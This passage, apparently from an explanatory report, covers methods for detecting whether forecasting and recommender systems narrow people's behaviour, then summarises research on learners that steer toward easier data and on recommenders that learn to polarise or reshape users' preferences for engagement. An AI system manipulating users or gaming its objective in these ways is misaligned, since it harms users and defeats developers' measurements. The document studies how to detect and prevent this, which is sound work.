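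Medical researchers have used such comparisons to find out whether a treatment works better for some patients than for others. A treatment that changes everyone's outcome by the same amount doesn't change the variance, so a difference in variance between the treatment and control groups suggests that the effect varies. *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects* (Mills, Higgins and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a trial of online therapy for depression. Four months after the trial began, the standard deviation of depression scores was 11.2 among the 113 patients in the therapy group and 13.5 among the 97 in the control group. The ratio of variances was 0.69, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.47 to 1.0, so even a difference of nearly a third was not quite statistically significant. Detecting a ratio of 0.69 with 80 percent power takes about 230 people per group. An A/B test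 large enough to detect a change in average viewing can likewise be much too small to detect a change in variance.

Mills and colleagues took two precautions that also apply to holdouts. Because some patients had dropped out, they checked whether those who stayed had differed in variance at the start. They also warn that variance often rises with the mean. If a recommender makes everyone watch 10 percent more, the variance of viewing time rises by 21 percent, which could hide a real narrowing. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean corrects for this when the quantity has a true zero, as minutes do.

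Some of the clearest evidence that a system can reduce variety comes from small writing experiments. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), the same people wrote essays alone and with two language models, in random order and on different topics. Essays written with InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, were significantly more alike than those written alone on 8 of 10 topics, although there were only 10 essays per topic in each condition. Help from either model also made the essays easier for GPT-2 to predict. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Arnold and colleagues in which predictive text led people to write shorter and more predictable image captions. These studies compared variety directly rather than inferring it from a slope. But they provide little evidence about what happens after months of use, when people have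 also read each other's machine-assisted writing.

### When the holdout changes too

A holdout measures the system's full effect only if the system does not affect the people in the holdout. On a large platform it often does, a problem called interference. People in the holdout talk to users of the system, watch videos it has made popular, and see recommendations from models trained on its users' clicks. If the system makes its users more uniform, some of that uniformity can spread to the holdout and hide the effect. Suppose residual variance would be 60 without the system, and is now 45 among users and 50 in the holdout. The experiment would show a fall of 10 percent, although the system caused a fall of 25 percent. If the holdout had changed as much as the users, the experiment would show no fall.

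The treatment in an experiment often affects the control group through shared training data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a test on a global recommender in which a quarter of the countries received an algorithm that promoted recent content. People in the other countries also watched more of this content if their tastes overlapped with those of the treated countries. The likely explanation is that clicks in the treated countries taught the shared system which new items appealed to similar people elsewhere. The evidence is correlational, as Brennan and colleagues acknowledge, but the pattern was almost absent among the treated countries, which fits this explanation.

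A company can train each arm's model only on that arm's data. Each model then has less data, so its forecasts may get worse, and that could itself change how people behave. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes complete isolation as often infeasible. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes reweighting the shared data so that each model trains on the mix it would have seen alone, but the company must then estimate the weights accurately.

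Even when each arm of an experiment has its own training data, the arms still share a catalogue. The number of videos that find an audience is a property of the whole catalogue, so an experiment that divides only the users cannot measure it for each arm. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore divided both users and videos on a large short-video platform. Users in each arm saw only that arm's videos, and all of a creator's videos went to the same arm. They also matched each arm's share of videos to its share of users, for example 5 percent of each, because so few users could hardly affect the whole catalogue.

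One arm reserved some places for new and little-watched videos, and the other used the normal system. Over three months, about 50 percent more videos in the first arm passed each of several popularity thresholds, from 10,000 to 10 million positive interactions. Each video's count began only after it stopped qualifying for the reserved places, so the extra exposure did not directly inflate the result. On this platform, then, many videos that could have found an audience did not find one under the normal recommender. The same design could test whether a recommender concentrates attention on fewer items, though users in both arms choose from a much smaller catalogue than usual.

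Brennan and colleagues simulated different designs with 100 users and 1,000 items. Dividing users and items together reduced bias the most under their main settings. But smaller catalogues and training sets can introduce a bias in the opposite direction, so no design was best for every pair of algorithms.

### Switching whole cities or periods

Another remedy is to give the same treatment to people who might influence each other. For example, a company can switch a system on in some cities and leave it off in others. In Brennan and colleagues' model, the remaining bias comes only from links between clusters, which here are cities. If a tenth of the total influence between users crosses city boundaries, randomising by city removes about nine tenths of the bias.

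Randomizing by city makes the sample much smaller, because each city counts as one independent unit. Suppose a city's variance normally changes by about 10 percent between periods for unrelated reasons. Detecting a 5 percent fall with 80 percent power then takes about 60 cities in each arm, however many people live in them. If a national system makes cities more like each other, variance within each city may not fall. The monitor should therefore also compare how similar the treated cities are to each other with how similar the untreated cities are.

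A service that operates in only one city can use a switchback experiment, which turns the system on and off for everyone in randomly chosen blocks of time. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that tests a higher fare on 20,000 requests, divided into 20 blocks of 1,000. The company makes only 20 random choices, however many requests each block contains.

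Effects can also carry over from one block to the next, especially when the system works by changing habits. Suppose the system eventually lowers residual variance from 60 to 45, and after each switch the variance moves half of the remaining distance to its new level each day. If the company switches daily, variance settles at about 50 on days with the system and 55 on days without it, so the experiment finds only a third of the true difference. If the company alternates weeks and leaves out the first three days of each, the measured difference is about 14 of the true 15, but 20 blocks take 20 weeks instead of 20 days. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes the trade-off between switching often and waiting for earlier effects to fade as a central question in designing such experiments.

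Liu and Zhong's test handles both carryover and small samples. Before the experiment, the analyst groups neighbouring blocks into sections. Afterwards, they keep only the sections in which every block had the same setting, and discard the start of each, where earlier settings might still have an effect. They then randomly reassign the sections' "on" and "off" labels many times and count how often the result is as extreme as the real one. The main version of the test uses averages, but a monitor could use the logarithm of each section's variance instead.

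If the company pairs its 20 blocks into 10 sections, only about five will be left, because the rest will have changed setting partway through. Five sections allow just 32 assignments, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 3.1 percent, and a two-sided test cannot reach the 5 percent level. Liu and Zhong also provide a test of how long effects last, which can help a company choose the length of its blocks.

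Switching several regions on separate schedules provides more random assignments. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) describes a method that adjusts these assignments as results arrive so that the treated and untreated regions stay comparable. The method covers effects that last for a limited time. The paper leaves effects that never fully fade and spillovers between regions to later work, and homogenisation through repeated retraining may involve both. For changes that build up over years, a long-running holdout of whole cities is probably more informative than any switchback.

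### The cost to the people in the experiment

These experiments have different drawbacks. Small amounts of noise make many forecasts slightly worse. A holdout denies some people a forecast but leaves them with the previous practice. Random predictions deliberately give people false information. The random-prediction test above needs 2,756 cases in total for 80 percent power. If a lender's usual predictions are right 80 percent of the time, replacing them with coin tosses would produce about 830 extra errors. That might be acceptable when choosing where to show a shirt on a web page, but it is hard to justify for loans and even harder for decisions about palliative care, another of Gower-Winter and Krempl's examples.

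Withholding a useful forecast can also do harm. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score that estimates the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some cases. If researchers refit the score to the resulting records, it will underestimate the risk for the women whom the aspirin protected. A holdout set of women treated without the score shows the risk when the score doesn't influence treatment, but more of these women will develop pre-eclampsia because their doctors will target aspirin less accurately.

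Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it is often unethical not to have a holdout. Without one, the score becomes less accurate for everyone as the population changes, whereas a holdout confines the harm to a small group. Under their assumptions, the total harm in a population of N grows no faster than N^(2/3), so the harm per person falls as the population grows. The holdout should be large enough to update the score well, but no larger, because its members don't benefit from the score.

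This argument depends on the benefit of a better score to future patients. It would be much weaker for a holdout used only to measure variance, particularly where the score is meant to make outcomes more uniform by preventing illness. But a hospital that already maintains a holdout for updating the score can also measure variance in it without further harm to patients. A holdout used only to measure variance is easier to defend for a video service, because going without recommendations for a few months does users little harm.

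Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be inappropriate to deploy a model if the effect is too small to detect with an acceptable number of experimental cases, unless a method without interventions can detect it. They add that such methods usually need more data than an experiment does.

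## Finding the cause without an experiment

An outside auditor usually can't withhold forecasts or add noise to them, and an operator may have legal or ethical reasons not to. Both can still look for events that changed who received forecasts, such as a launch that reached some cities before others. They can also study how outcomes respond to outside shocks, or try to estimate the effect of forecasts from logs. Each method replaces random assignment with an assumption about what would have happened without the system. Data can make that assumption more or less plausible but can't prove it.

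### Comparing changes in spread

Suppose a video service launches in some cities and not in others. The auditor measures the variance of daily viewing in both groups of cities, before and after the launch, and subtracts one change in log variance from the other:

effect = ln(launch cities after / before) − ln(other cities after / before)

This applies difference-in-differences, a standard method for comparing averages, to spread.

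| | Variance before | Variance after | Ratio | Change in log variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch cities | 100 | 72 | 0.72 | −0.329 |
| Other cities | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| Difference | | | 0.80 | −0.223 |

Variance fell by 10 percent where there was no launch, so the auditor would have expected a variance of 90 in the launch cities. It was actually 72, which is 20 percent lower. Quality Digest's *Three Paths to Better Processes* describes how engineers use a similar log ratio to find out which factory settings affect variation.

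The estimate is right only if variance would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both groups. If a football tournament adds 20 to the variance everywhere, variance rises by 20 percent in the launch cities and 40 percent in the others, and the method gives a 14 percent reduction that never happened. Comparing absolute changes in variance would give the right answer in this case, but not if the tournament raised variance everywhere by the same percentage. The auditor should therefore check whether the two groups' variances changed by similar percentages or similar amounts over several periods before the launch, and choose the comparison before looking at later data.

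Large samples don't remove this problem. With 10,000 independent, normally distributed observations behind each of the four variances, the standard error is about 0.028, so chance in sampling people is very unlikely to produce a difference of −0.223. But a local event could produce a difference that large if each group contains only one city.

When a launch is staggered, cities still waiting for the system can serve as the comparison. The auditor must assume that the company didn't base the launch order on how it expected viewing to change, and that the early cities didn't influence the later ones. Cities that already have the system make a poor comparison because its effect may still be growing. In the earlier retraining example without fresh noise, each round cut residual variance by 36 percent. If one city launches while another is in its third round, variance falls by 36 percent in both,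 so comparing them would show no effect.

Outages allow the opposite comparison, because they briefly take forecasts away from people who are used to them. The auditor must assume that whatever caused the outage didn't also affect the outcome, which would be false if a sudden rush of viewers crashed the server. Outages may also be too short to show the full effect. If residual variance recovers as gradually as in the switchback example, a one-day outage raises it from 45 only halfway back to 60, and a one-hour outage raises it by less than half a point.

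Some systems act only when a score crosses a cut-off. If a service sends reminders to users with a score of at least 50, users at 49 and 51 should be similar in other respects, so a sudden difference in their residual variance suggests that the reminders caused it. This inference holds only if nothing else changes at 50 and people can't adjust their scores to land on one side. The result applies only to people near the cut-off. If the company privately calculated scores before the launch, the auditor can also check whether the difference already existed then.

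### Disturbances that should have moved the outcome

A different approach starts with outside shocks. Powers (1989) argued in *Living Control Systems* that behaviour is a way of controlling what one perceives, not a response to a stimulus. A driver in a crosswind keeps adjusting the wheel, so the car stays in its lane. Someone looking only at the car's position might conclude that the wind had no effect.

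Powers's test for a controlled variable looks for this kind of opposition:

1. Choose a quantity that something might be holding steady.
2. Calculate how far a known disturbance would move it if nothing opposed the disturbance.
3. Apply the disturbance, or wait for one, and measure how far the quantity moves.
4. If it moves much less than expected, look for an action that cancelled the disturbance.
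5. Check that the suspected controller can sense the quantity, and that the stability disappears when it can no longer sense it or act on it.

An auditor could use a shock such as a rail strike to test whether forecasts pull people's behaviour towards them. Suppose a strike adds ten minutes to people's daily viewing in cities without the video service, but only eight in similar cities with it. This would happen if people moved a fifth of the way towards forecasts that took no account of the strike. If the service's forecasts also rose by ten minutes because of the strike, viewing would rise by the full ten and the test would miss the pull. The auditor therefore needs shocks that aren't reflected in the forecasts, and a good estimate of their effect without the system.

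A response can also be small without the system controlling it. For example, people may have no more free time, or a rival service may have taken the extra viewers. The last step of the test helps rule out such causes. If the auditor can't switch the system off, an outage that coincides with a shock can provide the evidence.

Process engineers ask how much more variance a controller could remove. The usual measure is the Harris index, which Harris and Seppala, in *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques*, explain for chemical plants and similar processes. If an adjustment takes b periods to have any effect, no feedback controller can cancel the effects of shocks during that delay. Let σ_a² be the variance of the fresh shock in each period, and ψ_j the share of a shock that remains j periods later. The lowest variance that feedback can achieve is

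σ_mv² = (1 + ψ₁² + … + ψ_{b−1}²) × σ_a²

and the index compares this with the observed variance, σ_y²:

η = 1 − σ_mv² / σ_y²

A value of 0 means feedback can't reduce the variance any further, and a value near 1 means feedback could remove almost all of it.

Suppose 80 percent of any departure from a city's usual average viewing carries over to the next day. If the daily shocks have a variance of 36, the total variance is 100. With a delay of three days, a perfect feedback controller could reduce the variance to a minimum of 36 × (1 + 0.64 + 0.41), or about 74. The index is therefore 0.26, meaning that the controller could remove about a quarter of the variance.

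The auditor can estimate all this from routine data if the delay is known, because feedback doesn't change a shock's effects until the delay has passed. If variance falls to 80 after a launch while the shocks and their early effects stay the same, the index drops to 0.08, as it would if the system had begun to counteract departures. If variance falls to 60, feedback with a three-day delay can't fully explain the drop. The shocks may have become smaller, the delay may be shorter, or the system may be able to predict shocks. Harris and Seppala recommend also calculating the index for longer delays when the delay is uncertain.

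A low index alone isn't evidence of control. The index equals the share of variance that the quantity's own past can predict b periods ahead, so it's zero for a series of coin tosses that nobody controls. A fall in the index after a launch is stronger evidence, though another change at the same time could have caused it. Stability also differs from predictability, because a tightly controlled quantity varies little, but its past doesn't help forecast the variation that remains.

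### Learning from logged forecasts

If a company has kept its forecasts, an auditor can train a second model to predict outcomes from both the original features and the forecast that each person received. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, examine when this reveals the effect of a forecast. The quantity they want is

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

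which is the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their forecast to ŷ. The "do" matters because forecasts usually differ between people for reasons that also affect their outcomes.

Most models are deterministic, so two people with the same features get the same forecast. Suppose that for people with feature X, the forecast F is always 2X and the average outcome is 3X. The average outcome might be 3X whatever the forecast, or X + F, or 1.5F. All three rules fit the log equally well. But if the company switches to a model that forecasts X, the average outcome would be 3X under the first rule, 2X under the second and 1.5X under the third. A larger log wouldn't help, because it would still contain no two people with the same X and different forecasts. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the forecast's effect on outcomes can't be recovered here without further assumptions.

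They also simulated the problem with American census records and artificial effects of forecasts on income. When the original forecasts came from a deterministic linear model, the second model attributed the whole outcome to the forecast. It predicted outcomes under a new forecaster less accurately than a model that ignored the original forecasts.

The simplest way to find the cause is to use randomness in the forecasts. A company may already add noise to protect privacy, so that similar people receive different forecasts. In simulations with 200,000 records, even a little noise was enough to identify the cause. Small deliberate changes, such as slightly different prices in different local markets, can also help. The confidence intervals that Li and colleagues derived for repeatedly retrained models rely on such changes. An auditor who learns that a company already makes them may not need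 a new experiment.

Without randomness, the auditor can sometimes use the difference in shape between forecasts and outcomes. If, apart from the forecasts' effect, outcomes depend on X in a straight line, but the forecasts follow a curve, any curve in the outcomes must come from the forecasts. This is the weakest of the solutions, because the auditor would wrongly attribute any curve that was already there to the forecasts, and can't tell from the log whether there was one. If the forecasts take only a few values, such as "high risk" and "low risk", the auditor can use the cut-off comparison described above. To apply the result to people far from the cut-off, the auditor must also assume that the forecast has the same effect on everyone.

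In the simulations, the second model performed well under each of these conditions. But the researchers built those conditions into the simulations, so the results don't show how often real systems meet them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the difficulty of identifying these effects an important obstacle in practice. The method also assumes that one person's forecast doesn't affect anyone else, and that forecasts change outcomes but not people's features.

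To study spread, the auditor could have the second model predict the squared gap between outcome and forecast, since the same conditions apply to this quantity. As with added noise, the auditor would also need records from before the launch, or from people who saw no forecast, to tell whether forecasts had made people more alike.

Without logged forecasts, an auditor could also easily mistake the effect of a model change for intrinsic drift. Suppose each extra minute on the forecast adds 0.2 minutes to viewing, and the company replaces its live model with one whose forecasts typically differ from the old model's by ten minutes. By a formula from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, the squared error of a model fitted to the old records then rises by 0.2² × 10², or 4.

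### Clinical models that change treatment

As with the pre-eclampsia score, effective treatment can make a correct forecast look wrong. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) describes the same problem in schools, where a pupil whom a model correctly identified as likely to drop out may graduate because the school intervened.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that forecasts whether patients will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can offer a follow-up appointment after five days. Suppose 100 patients would each have a 50 percent chance of readmission without one. Doctors book appointments for 80 of them, which halves their risk, so 20 of the 80 are readmitted, along with 10 of the other 20. The observed rate is 30 percent, so the model's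 forecasts seem too high.

One correction gives each untreated patient a weight of 1 divided by the probability of going untreated. In this example the weight is 5, so the 20 untreated patients represent all 100 and give the right rate of 50 percent. A monitor can use the same weights to estimate what the variance would have been without the appointments, which here is 0.25, compared with 0.21 in the actual records.

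The weights work only if every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated and if the records include everything that influences both treatment and outcome. Accurate models make the first condition harder to meet. If doctors trust a model so much that they treat 99 percent of the patients it flags, each untreated patient has to represent 100 flagged patients. The hospital must also learn how doctors treat patients once they can see the forecasts, so Feng and colleagues propose a study period immediately after launch, before monitoring begins.

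They compared several monitoring methods in 12 simulated settings. The unadjusted method was the fastest to raise an alarm when risk changed for all patients, partly because treatment had already reduced the accuracy it measured, but it could be one of the slowest in other settings. The most powerful adjusted method checked whether forecasts were too extreme for particular groups of patients, given the treatment they received. This method needs no weights, but with ordinary hospital records it still assumes that doctors don't act on relevant information missing from the data. Randomising treatment sped up detection only in some settings.

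*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) showed that a hospital can sometimes monitor untreated patients alone even if doctors act on signs of illness that the records omit. Suppose the untreated patients therefore always have a risk five points below the average for patients with the same forecast. If the untreated patients' rate rises from 25 to 32 percent, the average risk for all patients with that forecast has risen from 30 to 37 percent. The constant gap cancels out when the hospital calculates the change, as a constant gap between cities does in difference-in-differences.

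The gap may not stay constant, because doctors' trust in a model changes with experience. In the 2022 simulations, the power to detect a change in risks dropped by 30 percent when doctors began to rely more on an unrecorded sign just as the risks changed. Heavy reliance on the model also delayed detection if the change mainly affected high-risk patients, since few of them remained untreated. Retraining delayed detection too, because it corrected the model while the monitor was still gathering evidence. With real data on nausea after surgery, the method raised an alarm about a fixed model during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained model stayed well calibrated (its predicted risks matched the observed rates).

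A forecast can also stay accurate because decisions based on it cause the harm it predicted. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of doctors who withdraw life-saving treatment because a patient is forecast to die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to reduce unnecessary radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. It decides to treat only those with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it would have helped.

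The table uses invented survival rates and two groups of equal size. Discrimination is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing | 40% | 20% |
| Outcome variance | 0.25 | 0.24 |
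| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Mean squared error of the original model | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Survival has fallen, yet the model performs better by both measures of accuracy. Refitting it would lower the error further, to 0.20, and make its forecast of 20 percent for fast-growing tumours correct.

A calibration check done before the model is refitted would show that something had changed, because the original model still forecasts 40 percent survival for patients whose actual survival rate is only 20 percent. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model calibrated before launch stays calibrated only if treatment doesn't change or changes only where it has no effect. But a beneficial change in treatment also breaks calibration, so the check doesn't distinguish benefit from harm.

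To interpret a change in accuracy, the monitor must know the earlier treatment policy. In the radiotherapy example, everyone used to receive treatment, so improved discrimination indicates harm. If nobody had received it and the model led doctors to treat patients with a good outlook, the same improvement would indicate benefit. If doctors start giving an effective drug to high-risk patients who previously got nothing, discrimination should get worse. These rules come from a model with two kinds of patient and a uniform earlier policy, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more varied policies to later work. Where possible, they recommend a trial that gives a random subset of caregivers access to the forecasts and compares patient outcomes between caregivers with and without access.

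### What to record at launch

Companies can't later reconstruct much of the evidence these methods use, so a monitor should ask for the following records from the start, and for any earlier data that exist.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Every forecast, the model version, and whether anyone saw it | Estimating the effect of forecasts |
| Features exactly as the model received them | Finding people with the same features but different forecasts |
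| Cut-offs, added noise and changes to either | Comparing people who received different forecasts by chance or by a narrow margin |
| Times and causes of launches and outages in each place | Difference-in-differences |
| Treatment or other action before and after launch | Weighting untreated cases and interpreting changes in accuracy |
| Typical delay between a forecast and people's response | Calculating the Harris index |

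The company should also run the model privately for several periods before launch, including in places that will get it later. This gives a baseline for both residual and outcome variance, and shows whether the places were already diverging.

A standard control chart may need adjusting to use this baseline. NIST's *Control chart for standard deviations* describes a chart that compares an instrument's current spread with the pooled spread from earlier measurements. The example chart has only an upper limit, because a failing instrument becomes less precise. A monitor meant to detect lost variety also needs a lower limit.

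Where possible, the monitor should also keep a measure of the outcome that the system can't influence, such as a survey of crime victims alongside police records.

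## Testing whether a learning algorithm seeks easier data

Ordinary retraining can narrow the data much as an algorithm that has learned to steer toward easier data would, so researchers can seldom tell from live records which has happened. They have instead tested learning algorithms in small artificial worlds, where they know how much steering would improve the score.

### Present, revealed and pursued

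Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance, revealed if training can teach that behaviour, and pursued if the learner adopts it. For example, a model could always raise its test score by memorising the test answers, so this incentive is always present. Developers hide it by keeping the test out of the training data.

We can directly observe only whether a learner pursues an incentive, so a learner that never steers toward easier data may still have a revealed incentive to do so. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on pieces of software.

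In the test for supervised learning, a model repeatedly forecasts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, with no other information. Both have a mean of zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is normally σ², but it drops to zero for one step whenever the previous forecast of y₂ was above 0.5. If ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the forecasts, the expected squared error at each step is

sσ² + ŷ₁² + 1 + ŷ₂²

where s is 0 if the last forecast of y₂ was above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Forecasting zero for both numbers gives the lowest error at the current step. Raising ŷ₂ to just above 0.5 adds 0.5², or 0.25, to the current error and takes σ² off the next one. A model that always does this has an average error of about 1.25, compared with 1 + σ² for an honest model, so steering pays when σ² is greater than 0.25. With σ² = 1, it reduces the average error from 2 to 1.25, although the forecasts of y₂ have become worse.

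Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each forecast in the direction that would have reduced the error just measured. For y₂, that direction is towards zero on average. The reduction in error on y₁ comes one step later, and the calculation does not connect it with the earlier forecast of y₂. Learners trained this way passed the test.

### Selection among many learners

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After each fixed number of training steps, it ranks the learners by their latest score and replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The gradient steps form an inner loop, and the copying forms an outer loop. Developers mainly use the method to find good settings, but because it also copies the learners'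 parameters, it can select directly for a particular forecast.

Training noise can create differences between learners for the outer loop to select on. If a learner updates after every observation with a learning rate of 0.1, its forecast of y₂ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.33 and is above 0.5 about 7 percent of the time. A learner whose forecast was above 0.5 just before the evaluation has a lower expected error in it. Its forecast has probably not changed much by the time it is copied, so its copies are more likely than other learners to forecast above 0.5.

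The learners often failed the test when the population was large. Krueger and colleagues expected this, because a larger population is more likely to contain an exceptional learner that steers, which the outer loop then copies. The learners also failed more often when the intervals were shorter, because the outer loop had more chances to act.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, from evolutionary biology, to calculate how fast selection spreads a trait during training. If selection copies learners without changing them,

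change in the average trait = Cov(relative fitness, trait)

where a learner's relative fitness is the number of copies it leaves, divided by the population average. Suppose two of ten learners forecast above 0.5, and the outer loop copies both over two honest learners. The steering learners have a fitness of 2, the replaced learners 0 and the other six 1. The covariance is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the share of learners that steer rises from 20 to 40 percent. A trait that goes with a high score can spread like this even if nobody has measured it.

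### A short-sighted agent that cooperates

Developers might try to prevent steering by rewarding an algorithm only for immediate results. Krueger and colleagues tested this approach with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table shows the agent's reward in each round.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
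| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The researchers set the algorithms to count only the current reward, so the agents should have defected. They almost always did without an outer loop, but they often cooperated under population-based training with a large population.

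Agents cooperated even when the outer loop acted after every step, before any delayed reward arrived. This is probably because an agent that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards at any given moment. A control experiment replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the agent to maximise its total reward over each interval. With that outer loop, agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step.

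A correlation between successive moves can cause failures without any outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from past rewards and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues set it to ignore future rewards and to act at random a tenth of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time. While the agent is cooperating, an occasional defection earns 0.5, which raises the estimate for defection until the agent switches. Each further defection then earns −0.5, so the estimate falls and the agent switches back. The two estimates stay almost equal. The pattern persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps.

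The failures occurred only with an artificial start, in which the agent's memory already held one bad experience of defecting and its previous move counted as cooperation. Without this kind of start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The result still shows that setting an algorithm to ignore the future doesn't guarantee that it will behave as if it had no influence on it.

### A toy news site

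Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. Seeing an article on a topic increases that user type's interest in it. Users of that type also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. The site therefore changes its audience whichever algorithm it uses, and the experiment tests whether selection makes the change faster or larger.

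The researchers ran 20 trials in which an outer loop compared 20 recommenders every ten steps and copied the most accurate ones, then repeated the trials without the copying. Copying made the recommenders accurate sooner, but the mix of users also changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single user type.

The recommenders under selection changed users less than the others did when accuracy was below 60 percent, and more when it was above. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only relatively strong learners can take advantage of steering. If so, a test on an early, weak version of a system could miss the problem. But the threshold is hard to interpret, because a narrower audience itself raises accuracy. The general pattern also depended on the simulation starting with users spread almost evenly across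 the types, and on the mix of users changing faster than their interests.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which trains several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to the next copy at every step. If there are more learners than steps between the outer loop's score comparisons, no learner returns to an earlier copy before the next comparison. When a learner makes its environment easier, the benefit then goes to the next learner in that copy.

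Suppose σ² = 1 in the supervised test and only one learner steers. Without swapping, its expected error is about 1.25, while the honest learners have an error of 2. With swapping, steering still adds 0.25 to its error, but it starts each step in an environment that an honest learner has just left, so its error is 2.25. The honest learner that takes over the environment it steered has an error of 1, so selection now favours honest forecasts.

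In both unit tests, swapping reduced failures to almost the level seen without an outer loop. It also eliminated the Q-learning failures. The main exception was small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and an outer loop that acted at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes in users on the simulated news site, and it slowed learning in the trials without selection. All the copies of the site began with the same audience, but each recommendation changed the users in only one copy. The best article for a given user type could then differ between copies, so a recommender's experience in one copy was a poor guide to the next. A company that rotated recommenders between countries or age groups might have the same difficulty.

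### Recommenders trained for long-term engagement

The 2020 experiments used very small models, and their recommender chose articles by predicting the next click. Later researchers tested recommenders that use reinforcement learning to plan over many interactions, so their incentive to influence users isn't hidden.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulated a recommender of political content trained by Q-learning to maximise long-term engagement. The recommender consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, so that later recommendations matching their new views succeeded more reliably. This shows that a standard algorithm can learn behaviour close to what Russell described. The simulation modelled its users on a known cause of opinion change, but its scale was much smaller than a real platform's.

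Carroll and colleagues simulated users who choose less randomly when they have certain preferences. A recommender can get more engagement from such users, so it can increase engagement by shifting other users towards those preferences. The table compares recommenders trained for immediate engagement with ones trained for engagement over ten recommendations. It also shows how well the items users chose matched their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

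| | Immediate | Long-term | Immediate, with penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value by starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value by preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, training for the long term raised engagement by 31 percent, but what users ended up choosing had no value by their original preferences. It also concentrated their preferences in one region. Training for immediate engagement had a similar but weaker effect, so it didn't prevent the narrowing.

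The penalised recommenders maximise the sum of all three rows, so moving users far from either comparison lowers their score. This worked in the simulation, but the long-term recommender lost 30 percent of its engagement, which put it below the unpenalised short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company might disagree.

A real company can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a user model on simulated logs and optimised the recommender against it. The penalty still worked almost as well. The user model ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated how far the unpenalised long-term recommender had shifted users' preferences. The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and it penalises any unusual change in taste, including changes that users might welcome. It may not protect outcome variance either,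 since people's viewing can become more regular without their preferences changing.

Companies now use long-term rewards in live products. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system on several parts of Pinterest that rewards recommendations for deeper sessions and for leading people to uses beyond their established interests. In A/B tests, engagement and retention rose. The reward for new uses might make behaviour more varied. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a method by Maystre and colleagues that values a recommendation partly by whether the user will form a habit of listening to the item. Habits are easier to forecast than occasional choices, so this reward could favour predictable listeners even though it doesn't measure accuracy. Neither paper measures whether this happens.

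### Chatbots trained on users' approval

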